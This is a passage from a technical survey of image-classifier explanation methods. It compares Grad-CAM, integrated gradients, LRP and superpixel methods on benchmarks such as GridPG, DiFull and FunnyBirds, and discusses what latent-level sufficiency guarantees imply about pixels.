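$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta^{(k)} + \sum_{q \in S} z_q\,\Delta_q^{(k)} + \sum_{q \notin S} \min\big(0, \Delta_q^{(k)}\big)$$

The method starts with all inputs in $S$ and removes (frees) them one by one, as long as the lead over every rival stays positive. For example, with one rival, $\delta = -1$, three inputs with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and weight differences of 4, 2 and −1, the lead starts at 3.4. Freeing the third input lowers it to 2.6, and freeing the second lowers it to 1.6. Freeing the first as well would lower it to −2, so the first input alone guarantees the label.

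Hoarau and colleagues show the result on the image by computing a pixel heatmap for each feature map in $S$, multiplying it by that map's weight for the predicted class, and adding up the products. They compute the heatmaps with integrated gradients or with DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues), which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image.

They tested this on photographs of cats, dogs and birds, with a small convolutional network that ends in 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. A sigmoid function keeps the activations between 0 and 1. The size of the set depended on the order of removal:

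| Rule for choosing the next input to remove | Average size (of 512) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the smallest lead as large as possible | 354 | 331 |
| Remove the smallest total contribution first | 372 | 6 |
| Original order | 434 | 5 |

Even the smallest sets contain 69% of the feature maps. Hoarau and colleagues judge the heatmaps only by example pictures. The full guarantee also requires a fixed range, which most current networks lack because a ReLU has no upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sample images, which would give a statistical guarantee instead.

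### What a latent guarantee says about pixels

An explanation may guarantee the label only while certain cells of the activation map keep their values. If someone outlines the squares under those cells on the photograph, keeping the pixels inside the outline does not guarantee the label, because the cells' values also depend on pixels outside it. Changing those outside pixels can change the values, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The attack of Sacha and colleagues on ProtoPNet worked this way.

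Outlining the cells' entire receptive fields instead gives a valid pixel guarantee. If another image has the same pixels there, the cells have the same contents and the label is the same. But at the last grid of most networks, this region is the whole photograph, so the guarantee applies only to identical photographs.

A network with small receptive fields solves only part of this problem. ProtoPNet uses each prototype's highest similarity to any cell, so ruling out an emperor beak generally requires information about every cell. For correctly labelled birds, the explanations contain about 14 pairs per cell on average. The label depends partly on what is absent from the picture, which a region marking a few visible parts cannot show.

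OPTIMUS-Prime's guarantee does not cover location. The inputs to the last layer are averages over the grid, so the guarantee would hold equally for a picture with the same averages and its parts in other places. The location comes entirely from DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, which do not guarantee sufficiency. The proof therefore does not show that the highlighted pixels would preserve the label, although Hoarau and colleagues write that the highlighted regions directly correspond to the minimal and sufficient concepts. A useful first check would be to keep only the pixels highlighted in the heatmaps and see whether the label stays the same.

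### What each combination repairs and inherits

| Method | What it repairs | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | noisy gradients, random masks | one weight per map, upsampling, altered images |
| Information bottleneck | heatmaps with no meaningful zero | upsampling, dependence on $\beta$, redundant evidence can score zero |
| Input bottleneck (Zhang and colleagues) | coarse grid | the choices made in the first bottleneck |
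| Activation matching | masks that preserve only the label | altered images, hand-set weights |
| Abductive explanation over pixels | dependence on one fill | very slow checks, small range of changes |
| Abductive Latent Explanations | incomplete lists of prototypes | no pixel region, very large sets |
| OPTIMUS-Prime | latent guarantees without a picture | pixel scores without a guarantee |

Only the first four methods can find a region for an ordinary ResNet-50. The pixel-level guarantees are still limited to small images, and the two latent methods require a prototype network or activations with a fixed range. Of the four, the information bottleneck produces the dark areas that are easiest to interpret, provided the reader takes them to describe cells. Activation matching gives a pixel region directly, but the region can't be trusted without a removal test.

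## Comparing methods at the same depth of the network

When a benchmark ranks Grad-CAM above integrated gradients, the result combines the effects of two differences between the methods. They use different formulas, and Grad-CAM normally explains only the head, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. In 2022, Rao and colleagues separated these differences by running every method at the same layers. Their 2024 journal version added deeper networks and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and most of the results below come from it.

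### Four pictures in one image

The main test is the grid pointing game, or GridPG, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021. It joins four ImageNet photographs of different classes into one composite of 448 by 448 pixels. The network produces a logit for each of the four classes, and the explanation method makes a heatmap for each logit. The heat should lie in the picture that shows the class. For picture $x_i$, the localisation score is its share of all the positive heat:

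$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A perfect heatmap gets 1, and a uniform one gets 0.25.

VGG19's head takes a 7 × 7 grid of cells, but the composite produces a 14 × 14 grid. The head therefore slides over the larger grid, taking 8 × 8 = 64 positions, and the logit is the average of its outputs.

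Unlike a test with hand-drawn boxes, GridPG does not penalise a heatmap for marking the road beside a car. But it assumes that the other three pictures hold no evidence for the class. To make this likely, Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The assumption can still fail. In one composite with two breeds of dog, occlusion marked both dogs when explaining the first breed's logit. The network may have used the second dog's features, so occlusion's low score does not prove that its heatmap was wrong.

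### Cutting the pictures off from each other

A stricter test, DiFull, removes this doubt. Each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own copy of the head, which is equivalent to zeroing every weight that connects a head to the other pictures. Each logit can then depend on only one picture, so any heat on another picture is an error. The masked VGG16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues applies the same principle to part of a single image. Because DiFull cuts connections instead of hiding pixels, it doesn't need values to replace hidden pixels.

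The top-left and bottom-right pictures in DiFull show the same class. A method that marks the class wherever it appears will mark both, although only one can affect the logit.

DiPart is a less strict version of DiFull. It splits the head but leaves the convolutional layers connected, so a picture can influence its neighbour's logit through receptive fields that cross the border. Its results were close to DiFull's, apart from a thin strip of heat along the borders.

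Rao and colleagues tested VGG19 and ResNet152 in most detail and five other convolutional networks more briefly. They applied each method to the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the deeper maps by bilinear interpolation. Each method produced 2,000 heatmaps per test. For GridPG, they explained four logits for each of 500 composites. For DiFull and DiPart, they used 1,000 composites and explained only the two matching corners of each.

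### Results by layer

The table summarises the results for VGG19.

| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, last layer | DiFull, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | near chance | good | nearly perfect |
| LRP, best settings | good | good | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | below chance | good | marks both copies |
| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | below chance | poor for about half the composites | marks both copies |
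| LayerCAM | weak and noisy | poor for about half the composites | nearly perfect |
| Occlusion | good for about half the composites | good | slightly below perfect |
| RISE | good for about half the composites | poor for about half the composites | noisy |

When applied to the input pixels, integrated gradients and input times gradient put positive heat outside the correct picture nearly as often as inside it. At the last layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Their scores rose steadily with depth in all seven networks, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did poorly except near the last layer.

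Grad-CAM fails at the input because the input has only three feature maps, one for each colour, and Grad-CAM gives each a single weight. The heatmap is then a mixture of the photograph's colour channels, which cannot separate a dog from a car. In deeper layers, some maps respond mainly to dogs, so a single weight per map is enough to highlight the dog.

ResNet152 has a pooled head, so some of the agreement at its last layer is automatic. Input times gradient is the same as HiResCAM at that layer, and HiResCAM matches Grad-CAM before the final ReLU on any network with a pooled head. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map, because the gradient of a linear head is constant along the path. The ReLU hardly matters, because the localisation score ignores negative values. The agreement on VGG19 is therefore more informative, since its head has three dense layers. A pooled head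 also gives every cell the same gradient, so the plain gradient scores exactly 0.25 at the last layer of ResNet152.

In DiFull, gradient methods passed at every layer, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected picture is zero. Their scores dropped slightly at deeper layers because upsampling spreads heat across the borders. Grad-CAM and the other methods with one weight per map marked both copies of the repeated class and scored lower than on GridPG. A method that marked both equally would score 0.5. The same averaging fault appears even on ResNet152, because separate heads make the gradient differ between pictures.

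### Blurring the pixel scores

Pixel-level noise might hide information about location in a heatmap. To test this, Rao and colleagues blurred the finished heatmaps with a Gaussian kernel of $K$ by $K$ pixels with a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the input with $K = 257$ then beat Grad-CAM at the last layer on GridPG, even though it explained the whole network. Its DiFull score fell slightly because some heat leaked over the borders.

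The blur raises the localisation score because it lets positive and negative pixel scores cancel. Suppose the pixel scores in the correct picture add up to +55 and −45, and those in each of the other three to +48 and −52. The localisation score counts only positive values, so it is 55/199, or 0.28. If a blur averages the scores within each picture, the correct picture is left with a total of +10 and the others with −4 each, so the localisation score is 1. The blur adds no information about the network. The noisy map already favoured the correct picture, but the localisation score did not reflect this because it ignores negative values.

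Rao and colleagues offer a related explanation. In a ReLU network, the sum of input times gradient over all pixels equals the logit, apart from constant terms. Summing over an area the size of the effective receptive field should then give that area's contribution to the output. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well, since the standard deviation for $K = 129$ is 32 pixels, about the same as the effective receptive field that Kim and colleagues measured in VGG-16.

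The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures as Grad-CAM. The next table gives the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's localisation scores at the last layer and each pixel method's scores at the input.

| Pixel method and network | No blur | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
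| Input times gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In the 2022 study, Rao and colleagues found a similar rise on VGG11, from 0.34 to 0.80. These correlations compare the methods' scores, not their heatmaps, and two methods can each put 80% of their heat in the right picture while marking different parts of it. The example heatmaps look alike, but nobody measured their overlap.

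The comparison also favours the pixel methods in that Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero before any blurring, so they cannot cancel positive ones. A fairer test would blur Grad-CAM's map before applying the ReLU.

On VGG11, the blur also gave higher GridPG scores than SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies, even at SmoothGrad's best noise level. SmoothGrad takes many more runs than the blur.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested whether smoothing also improves faithfulness. They filtered out the fine-grained part of gradient maps and measured the insertion area minus the deletion area. Filtering improved every gradient method on ResNet50V2, and the results were similar on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. They traced much of the noise in the gradients to max pooling and strides, and found that replacing max pooling with average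 pooling reduced it.

Smooth maps tend to score higher on insertion, so this gain could have little to do with the network. Muzellec and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment, where they used the gradient to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The filtered gradient predicted this almost as well as the original, so the fine speckle contains little of the gradient's information about how the network responds.

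### Batch normalisation

On ResNet152, blurring improved integrated gradients but not input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which ResNets have and the original VGG networks lack. A batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales each feature map so that its values are centred on zero, then adds a learned constant.

Suppose a feature supports a class and its activation usually lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. After centring, an activation of 4.5 becomes −0.5. Multiplying it by a positive weight in the next layer gives a negative product, so the feature looks like evidence against the class. Centring has moved the contribution of the mean into a constant, which input times gradient leaves out. If the signs no longer separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, letting positive and negative values cancel cannot reveal the right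 region.

They tested their explanation on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. A wider blur brought no systematic improvement, as on the ResNets, which supports the explanation. Integrated gradients probably avoids the problem because its scores add up to the full change in the output from the baseline, so none of that change is lost to constants.

Convolutional networks after VGG commonly use batch normalisation, so the success of blurred input times gradient on VGG19 is weak evidence that it will work on them. Blurred integrated gradients is the safer choice, but its agreement with Grad-CAM reached only 0.48 on ResNet152.

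### Relevance propagation and its settings

LRP was the only method that localised well at all three layers. This result depends on the rule that divides relevance between a neuron's inputs. Rao and colleagues varied a setting called $\gamma$, which multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before the division. In the earlier example, a neuron with relevance 4 had received 5 and −4.9 from two inputs. The shares are then:

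| $\gamma$ | Share of the first input | Share of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −196 |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | −14.5 |
| infinite | 4 | 0 |

LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, especially at the input. The commonly used value of 0.25 and an infinite $\gamma$, which ignores negative contributions, worked well on both networks.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to be less impressed by LRP's good localisation scores. If LRP passes relevance back only along positive contributions, each relevance score keeps the sign it had at the last layer. The location highlighted in the pixel map then comes largely from the last grid, where localisation was already good. The map leaves out the negative contributions in the layers between, which are part of how the network computes its output.

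The infinite setting can mark a picture that has no influence. In DiFull, Rao and colleagues inserted an extra layer with two neurons, one giving the sum of the activations from the disconnected pictures and the other giving the negative of that sum. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network computes the same function. If the connected picture supplies 2 and the two neurons supply +98 and −98, the total is still 2, but a rule that counts only positive contributions sends 98% of the relevance to the disconnected pictures. Ordinary networks don't contain such a layer, but the example shows that LRP's pass on DiFull depends on how the network is written. The same issue arises in practice with batch normalisation layers, which software can merge with their neighbours or treat separately, and LRP may give different maps in the two cases.

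### Equal predictions, unequal scores

The localisation score also depends on a part of the last layer that has no effect on the predictions. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, point out that adding the same weights $\Delta w$ to every class raises all the logits of an image by the same amount. The softmax cancels the change, so the probabilities stay the same. The heatmaps do not. For CAM, the new map is

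$$\text{new } M^c_{ij} = M^c_{ij} + \sum_k \Delta w_k A^k_{ij}$$

and the added term is the same for every class. With LRP, two such heads had GridPG scores of 65.7% and 11.9% in the example that Gairola and colleagues show, although they gave identical probabilities for every image.

Cross-entropy loss is the same for heads that differ only by a constant added to all the logits, so the part of the weights common to all classes is partly an accident of training. Gairola and colleagues retrained only the last layer with binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class and penalises such a constant. Localisation improved consistently across many networks and explanation methods. Another remedy would be to explain the class logit minus the average of all the logits, which cancels the constant.

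The arbitrary part of a network's last layer affects a comparison of two methods on one network less, because both methods explain the same logit. It makes comparisons between networks less certain. A lower GridPG score for ResNet152 than for VGG19 could come from the arbitrary part of ResNet152's last layer.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues repeated the same-layer comparison with 12 methods on four convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 100 composites per method. To test stability, they made 100 noisy copies of each image and kept a pixel only if its score stayed in the top $K$ per cent in more than 75% of the copies, with a statistical margin. Their certified localisation score is the share of these stable pixels that lie in the correct picture.

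Most methods again did better at the last layer. Activation methods did worse than chance at the input, and at the last layer they did worse on the transformer than on the convolutional networks. Unlike in the earlier study, the plain gradient did well at the input of several networks, but almost none of its pixels were stable, so its score is based on very few pixels.

RISE was among the best methods at both layers, although Rao and colleagues had found that it performed poorly. The scoring probably explains much of the difference, because RISE gives positive scores even to irrelevant pixels. If every pixel in the right picture scores 1 and every pixel in the other three pictures scores 0.5, the ordinary localisation score is only 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The certified score uses ranks, so the same map gets a perfect score at $K$ = 10%. Anani and colleagues also used 6,000 masks instead of 1,000,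 but Rao and colleagues had found similar results with 6,000 in some of their experiments.

A removal test on ResNet-18 compared the methods at equal depth without composites. At the input, removing the pixels that LRP and RISE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence fastest, and removing Grad-CAM's lowered it least. At the last layer, removing the first batch of pixels changed the predicted label for most methods, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which localised no better than chance there. Anani and colleagues suspect that cutting these two methods' grid-like patterns out of the image disrupts the network, which would be another case of missingness bias. The removal test therefore gives little support to the good localisation scores at the last layer.

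Other recent studies vary the networks more widely but do not hold the layer constant. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest when the target was a box around the object, but a stricter comparison with pixel-level outlines suggested that much of their lead arose because the box test was too easy to separate the methods. *DAVE* (2026) uses GridPG on vision transformers, but it compares enlarged patch-level maps with maps computed at the pixels, so the effect of the method is again not separated from the effect of the map's coarseness.

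A comparison can control for coarseness separately from depth. *Playing the network backward* (2026) averages every heatmap over squares of 16 by 16 pixels before checking whether its peak falls on the object. This brought the leading methods' scores closer together on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM was still among the leaders on ResNet-50, along with LayerCAM and a version of LRP, so coarse cells alone do not explain its good results there.

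### Whether depth makes the question easier

Rao and colleagues argue that a method may score higher at the last layer only because the task is easier there. A method applied at the input pixels of ResNet152 has to explain more than 150 additional layers. Features at the last layer also tend to be specific to a class, so even a simple formula can find the right picture.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) defends using the last layer by arguing that only the final features represent everything the network has extracted from the image. That is a good reason to explain those features when the goal is to find which of them produced the label. It does not show which pixels produced the features, and GridPG is too coarse to reveal mistakes in locating those pixels. Each picture is 224 pixels wide, or seven cells of ResNet152's last grid. If upsampling moves the heat from a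 bird's beak to its wing, the heat stays within the right picture, so the score does not change.

DiFull has the same limit. Rao and colleagues note that it cannot test where a method places heat within the connected picture, because nobody knows which pixels there mattered. A method that scattered random heat over that picture and left the others blank would score 1. Passing DiFull is therefore only weak evidence for a method, though failing it is strong evidence against one.

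The composites also differ from the images that people usually want explained. Each contains four scenes with sharp borders between them, and all the photographs were easy for the network to classify. A doctor is more likely to want an explanation of a doubtful case, where the evidence may be small or close to evidence that points the other way.

Within these limits, the study weakens one common argument for activation methods. Grad-CAM's advantage over pixel gradients on such benchmarks comes largely from using a deeper layer. On VGG19, blurring the pixel scores was enough to find the right picture. The evidence from ResNet152 is weaker, because blurring works with only one of the two pixel methods and the blurred scores agree less with Grad-CAM.

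## Direct contests between activation regions and superpixels

Running every method at the same layer separates the effect of the formula from the effect of the layer's depth. In practice, though, people choose between complete methods, each with its usual kind of region. CAM gives a smooth patch around the brightest cells of a small grid, and LIME gives superpixels. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) compared the two kinds of region at equal area on the same images. Other researchers have tested both kinds of method on images with planted features, so that they knew beforehand what the network must use.

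### Two algorithms that match parts of images

Case-based explanation justifies a label by showing a similar training image. Kenny and colleagues wanted to mark the part of a new photograph that produced its label and the part of a training photograph from which the network had learned that label. Their two algorithms explain existing networks, unlike ProtoPNet, which makes such comparisons too but requires training a special network.

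The latent algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the convolutional layers and keep the last grid of activations.
2. Compute an activation map, such as CAM, and select the cell with the highest score, $\omega_{\text{test}}$.
3. Find the training images (up to 50) whose inputs to the last layer are most similar to those of the photograph.
4. Search the grids of these images for the cell whose contents are closest to the selected one:

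$$\min_{n,i,j}\; \|\omega_{\text{test}} - C_{(n,i,j)}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_{(n,i,j)} > \frac{\max(M_n)}{\alpha}$$

Here $C_{(n,i,j)}$ denotes the contents of cell $(i,j)$ in training image $n$, and $M_n$ is that image's activation map. The condition limits the search to cells that mattered in their own image. With $\alpha = 5$, a cell's score must exceed a fifth of the highest score in its map. Without this condition, the search could return a patch of grass that resembles the selected cell but contributed nothing to the training image's label. The explanation shows each cell as the box of pixels beneath it, so it relies on the same assumption as any other enlarged grid.

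The superpixel algorithm uses LIME to choose a superpixel in the new photograph. It then hides the rest of the image, enlarges the superpixel to the network's input size, and records the numbers that enter the last layer. It does the same for every superpixel in the similar training images and picks the closest match. LIME would have needed over a year to process all of ImageNet's training images, so the algorithm scores their superpixels with a faster method, the class logit when only that superpixel is visible. A setting $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$.

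Both algorithms therefore match parts by their internal activations, but they differ in how they choose a part and where they draw its border. In one example, a network had labelled a zebra as a fence. The superpixel algorithm marked the blue background and the grass, and matched them with similar areas in training photographs of fences.

### Showing or hiding equal areas

The first experiment tested only the regions in the new photograph, without the matching step. Kenny and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a region: CAM, feature activation maps (FAMs, which Kenny and Keane had proposed in 2019 for case-based explanation), LIME, their faster superpixel score, and random selection. They used the first 500 validation images from each of two datasets: CUB-200, with a ResNet34 they had fine-tuned on its bird species, and ImageNet, with a pre-trained ResNet50.

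For each image, they isolated a superpixel, then took a region of the same size from the brightest part of each activation map. They scored the keep test by the logit of the original label and the removal test by how far that logit fell. They repeated the tests with different numbers of superpixels per image, which changed the region size. The comparison with LIME used regions of about 5% of the image, or about two and a half cells of a 7 by 7 grid.

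Superpixels did best in the keep test, most clearly when an image had more than 30 of them. CAM and FAMs did well more consistently across the tests, with CAM the better of the two. In the removal test on ImageNet, every method did poorly, and all the superpixel methods did worse than chance. Kenny and colleagues conclude that CAM does best overall. Their networks have pooled heads, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have selected the same regions as CAM.

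The removal test was added because the keep test could have favoured the faster superpixel score, which ranks superpixels by the same logit that the keep test measures. Any such advantage was probably small, since LIME, which fits its scores to images with many superpixels visible, performed about as well as the faster score.

### Whether the hole keeps the object's outline

One of the two explanations Kenny and colleagues offer for the removal results on ImageNet is that the photographs often contain many objects that support the label, so hiding one small region changes little. This would bring every method close to chance but would not push superpixels below it.

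Their second explanation is that a superpixel follows the edges of an object, so the hole it leaves still has the object's outline. The activation regions, including the random ones, are smooth patches that cut across edges and distort the object more. Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment with black patches over sunglasses showed that ResNet-50 can recognise an object by the outline of a patch. The explanation also fits the difference between the datasets, since the outline of a head may be enough to distinguish a dog from a car but is little help in telling 200 bird species apart.

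Kenny and colleagues consider the explanation likely because the problem affected all the superpixel methods and did not appear in the keep test. The second reason is weak because a superpixel shown alone on a plain background also has the outline of part of the object, which should raise the class score. If outlines matter, they worsen the superpixels' results in the removal test and improve them in the keep test, so the superpixels' win may also come partly from their shape.

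The comparison with chance is also flawed, because the random regions were smooth patches too. A superpixel in the right place was compared with a randomly placed patch that had a more damaging shape. Randomly chosen superpixels would have been a better baseline. If they also did worse than random patches, the shape would be to blame. Another check would be to hide a smooth patch of the same area, centred on the chosen superpixel. Without such tests, the outline explanation is plausible but unproven, and the result doesn't show that superpixels mark the wrong places.

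### Hiding regions in the training images

The second experiment tested which parts of the training images the networks needed. Kenny and colleagues hid the regions of these images that each method scored highly, fine-tuned the networks for 2,500 steps, and measured their accuracy on the test set. A larger drop in accuracy suggests that the hidden regions had supported the predictions. The experiment resembles ROAR, but it starts from the trained network instead of training a new one. When the researchers hid the training images completely, accuracy fell to chance, so 2,500 steps were enough for the networks to lose what they had learned.

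The superpixels differed most from random regions when every superpixel with a positive score was hidden:

| What the training images lacked | Accuracy on CUB-200 (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random regions | 61.55 | 68.41 |
| Superpixels with positive scores | 45.86 | 65.68 |
| Difference | 15.69 | 2.73 |

The small difference on ImageNet is partly due to the size of the regions. The superpixels covered about 66% of each photograph on average. Any two regions of that size share at least about half their area, so hiding a random region of that size removes much of the same evidence.

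With $\alpha$ between 3 and 20, hiding the CAM regions lowered accuracy significantly more than hiding FAM or random regions. Kenny and colleagues then compared all the methods directly, adding superpixels in order of their score until the hidden areas were roughly equal in size. CAM lowered accuracy the most, and FAMs and superpixels had about the same effect. All three lowered accuracy more than random hiding in nearly every comparison.

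This is evidence for CAM across larger areas than in the first experiment, but it has limits. The superpixels came from the faster score, because LIME, which had done slightly better in the first experiment, was too slow to include. The experiment took about two months on two graphics processors, so it covers only one network per dataset. Fine-tuning also changes the network, and Kenny and colleagues advise some caution about the results.

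The latent algorithm is much faster. With ten similar training images and no graphics processor, it took about 2 seconds per explanation, compared with about 60 for the superpixel algorithm. Most of the gap comes from the number of network runs. If each training image has 30 superpixels, and each superpixel needs one run for its score and another for its contents, the superpixel algorithm needs 600 runs for ten images, plus LIME's runs on the new photograph. The latent algorithm needs only one run per image. However, the superpixel algorithm also works on networks without convolutional layers.

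Kenny and colleagues also asked 163 people to rate whether labels were correct, mostly for misclassified ImageNet photographs. In one of two sets of pictures, CAM boxes raised the average rating of ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04 out of 5. The study's results cannot be used to rank activation regions against superpixels, because it compared CAM boxes only with no boxes and a rating of the label does not show whether the box marked what the network used.

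### Planting an artefact

On ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network used. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, who are not the group behind CAM, changed the training data so that only one area could be useful:

1. They took photographs of two bird species that networks often confuse, and replaced the labels with random ones.
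2. They altered a known area in the photographs with the positive label. They blurred the border, darkened the centre, shifted the colours in a stripe, added noise to a stripe or printed a watermark.
3. They trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on the result.

The birds no longer predict the label, so a network with high accuracy must be using the alteration. More generally, if each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$ and gets the opposite one otherwise, a network that uses only the birds has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Of 100 networks trained with $r = 0.5$, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

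The known area has to include every place where the alteration could have appeared. A network can recognise a negative photograph by the *missing* watermark, so a heatmap that marks the empty corner is right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues measured the share of the heat that fell in this area, $F$:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For the accurate networks, the share should be close to 1. A random heatmap gets whatever fraction of the image $F$ covers.

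They tested Grad-CAM, which is the same as CAM on this network, along with LIME, which uses superpixels, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and SHAP. SHAP applies the Shapley method from economics, and their version estimates its values from pixel gradients. None of the five methods consistently came close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, ahead of both Grad-CAM and LIME, with an average share of 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. The other 31% of its heat fell on pixels that had almost nothing to do with the label.

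Several methods found a watermark more easily than its absence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that LIME can hide a watermark but cannot create one by hiding superpixels. They also expected LIME's segmentation program to miss faint alterations. A band of weak noise has no edge for a superpixel to follow, so its pixels may end up in superpixels that extend well beyond the band. But when they varied how visible the alterations were, only SHAP showed a steady trend, and only for watermarks. The share-of-heat measure also puts coarse heatmaps at a disadvantage, because even if CAM peaks in the middle of a narrow stripe, interpolation spreads some of its heat to both sides.

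### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, out of 2,592 possibilities. To remove evidence such as the beak, the software draws the same scene again without it, so there is no gap to fill. Half of the training pictures could also lack parts, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input.

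A part's importance is the drop in the logit when that part is removed. This measures what the trained network depends on, whatever the designers intended. To compare methods, Hesse and colleagues convert each heatmap into a list of marked parts. A part counts as marked if it contains more than a certain percentage of the heat or, for LIME, if enough of its pixels are selected. They choose the percentage that best balances marking relevant parts against leaving out irrelevant ones.

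In the table, the keep test gives the share of pictures whose label stayed the same when only the marked parts were kept. The removal test gives the share whose label changed when those parts were removed. The next column gives the share of irrelevant parts and background objects that the method left unmarked. Higher is better throughout.

| Network | Method | Keep test (%) | Removal test (%) | Irrelevant items left unmarked (%) | Overall score |
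|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 97 | 93 | 87 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | LIME | 88 | 90 | 92 | – |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 92 | 92 | 97 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 73 | 70 | 84 | 0.78 |
| VGG16 | Input times gradient | 71 | 69 | 94 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 74 | 69 | 74 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 94 | 92 | 78 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 94 | 88 | 81 | 0.81 |
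| ResNet-50 | RISE | 75 | 74 | 63 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | Input times gradient | 61 | 53 | 54 | 0.64 |

The overall score also measures whether a method ranks the parts correctly and whether its heatmap changes with the class. The benchmark could not measure either quality for LIME, because LIME's maps show only whether a pixel matters, not how much. Both qualities therefore count as zero in LIME's overall scores (0.30 on VGG16 and 0.29 on ResNet-50), so the table omits those scores.

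On VGG16, Grad-CAM beat LIME in both tests and matched integrated gradients overall. On ResNet-50, it did far worse than both. VGG16's last convolutional grid is twice as fine as ResNet-50's in each direction, and the birds' parts are small, so one ResNet-50 cell can cover both an eye and a beak. Hesse and colleagues likewise suspect that coarse methods miss small parts. But RISE and input times gradient also did worse on ResNet-50, so the grid probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

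In the removal test on ResNet-50, removing the parts of the artificial birds that LIME had marked changed the label in 92% of pictures, compared with 69% for Grad-CAM. LIME also left slightly more irrelevant items unmarked, so its higher score did not come from marking more. In the experiment of Kenny and colleagues, by contrast, superpixels did worse than chance when they were hidden in ImageNet photographs. This difference fits the outline explanation, because the redrawn bird pictures contain no hole with an informative outline. It doesn't confirm that explanation, because the experiments also differ in that each artificial picture contains a single bird and the test removes whole parts instead of superpixels.

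None of the methods ranked the parts well. On VGG16, their scores convert to an average rank correlation with the parts' measured importance of 0.50 for Grad-CAM and 0.34 for integrated gradients. On ResNet-50, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.18. These heatmaps may help someone find important parts, but they give little information about which part matters most.

Hesse and colleagues also checked ProtoPNet, which inspired the latent algorithm of Kenny and colleagues. Of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet matched with a prototype, only 510 touched the same kind of part as the prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five different parts.

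The software removes one part at a time, so the measured importances, like sliding occlusion, can miss duplicated evidence. If the beak and the tail are each enough for the label, the benchmark may score both as irrelevant, and a heatmap that marks them then gets a lower score.

### Known features in 2025 and 2026

Planting a feature does not guarantee that a trained network uses it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence a particular model. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the features that determine the label are a reliable ground truth only for handcrafted models, because a trained network may work differently from how the data's designers intended.

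In XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses, the pixels that count as relevant can differ from the pixels a network relies on. Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows a tetromino, a shape made of four squares, on background noise, and only the shape's pixels count as relevant. Suppose a pixel in the shape has the value $s + n$, where $s$ depends on the class and $n$ is noise, and a background pixel has the value $n$. A network can subtract the second from the first and recover $s$ exactly. Its output then depends on the background pixel, although that pixel alone contains no information about the class. A heatmap that marks the background pixel is faithful to the network, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

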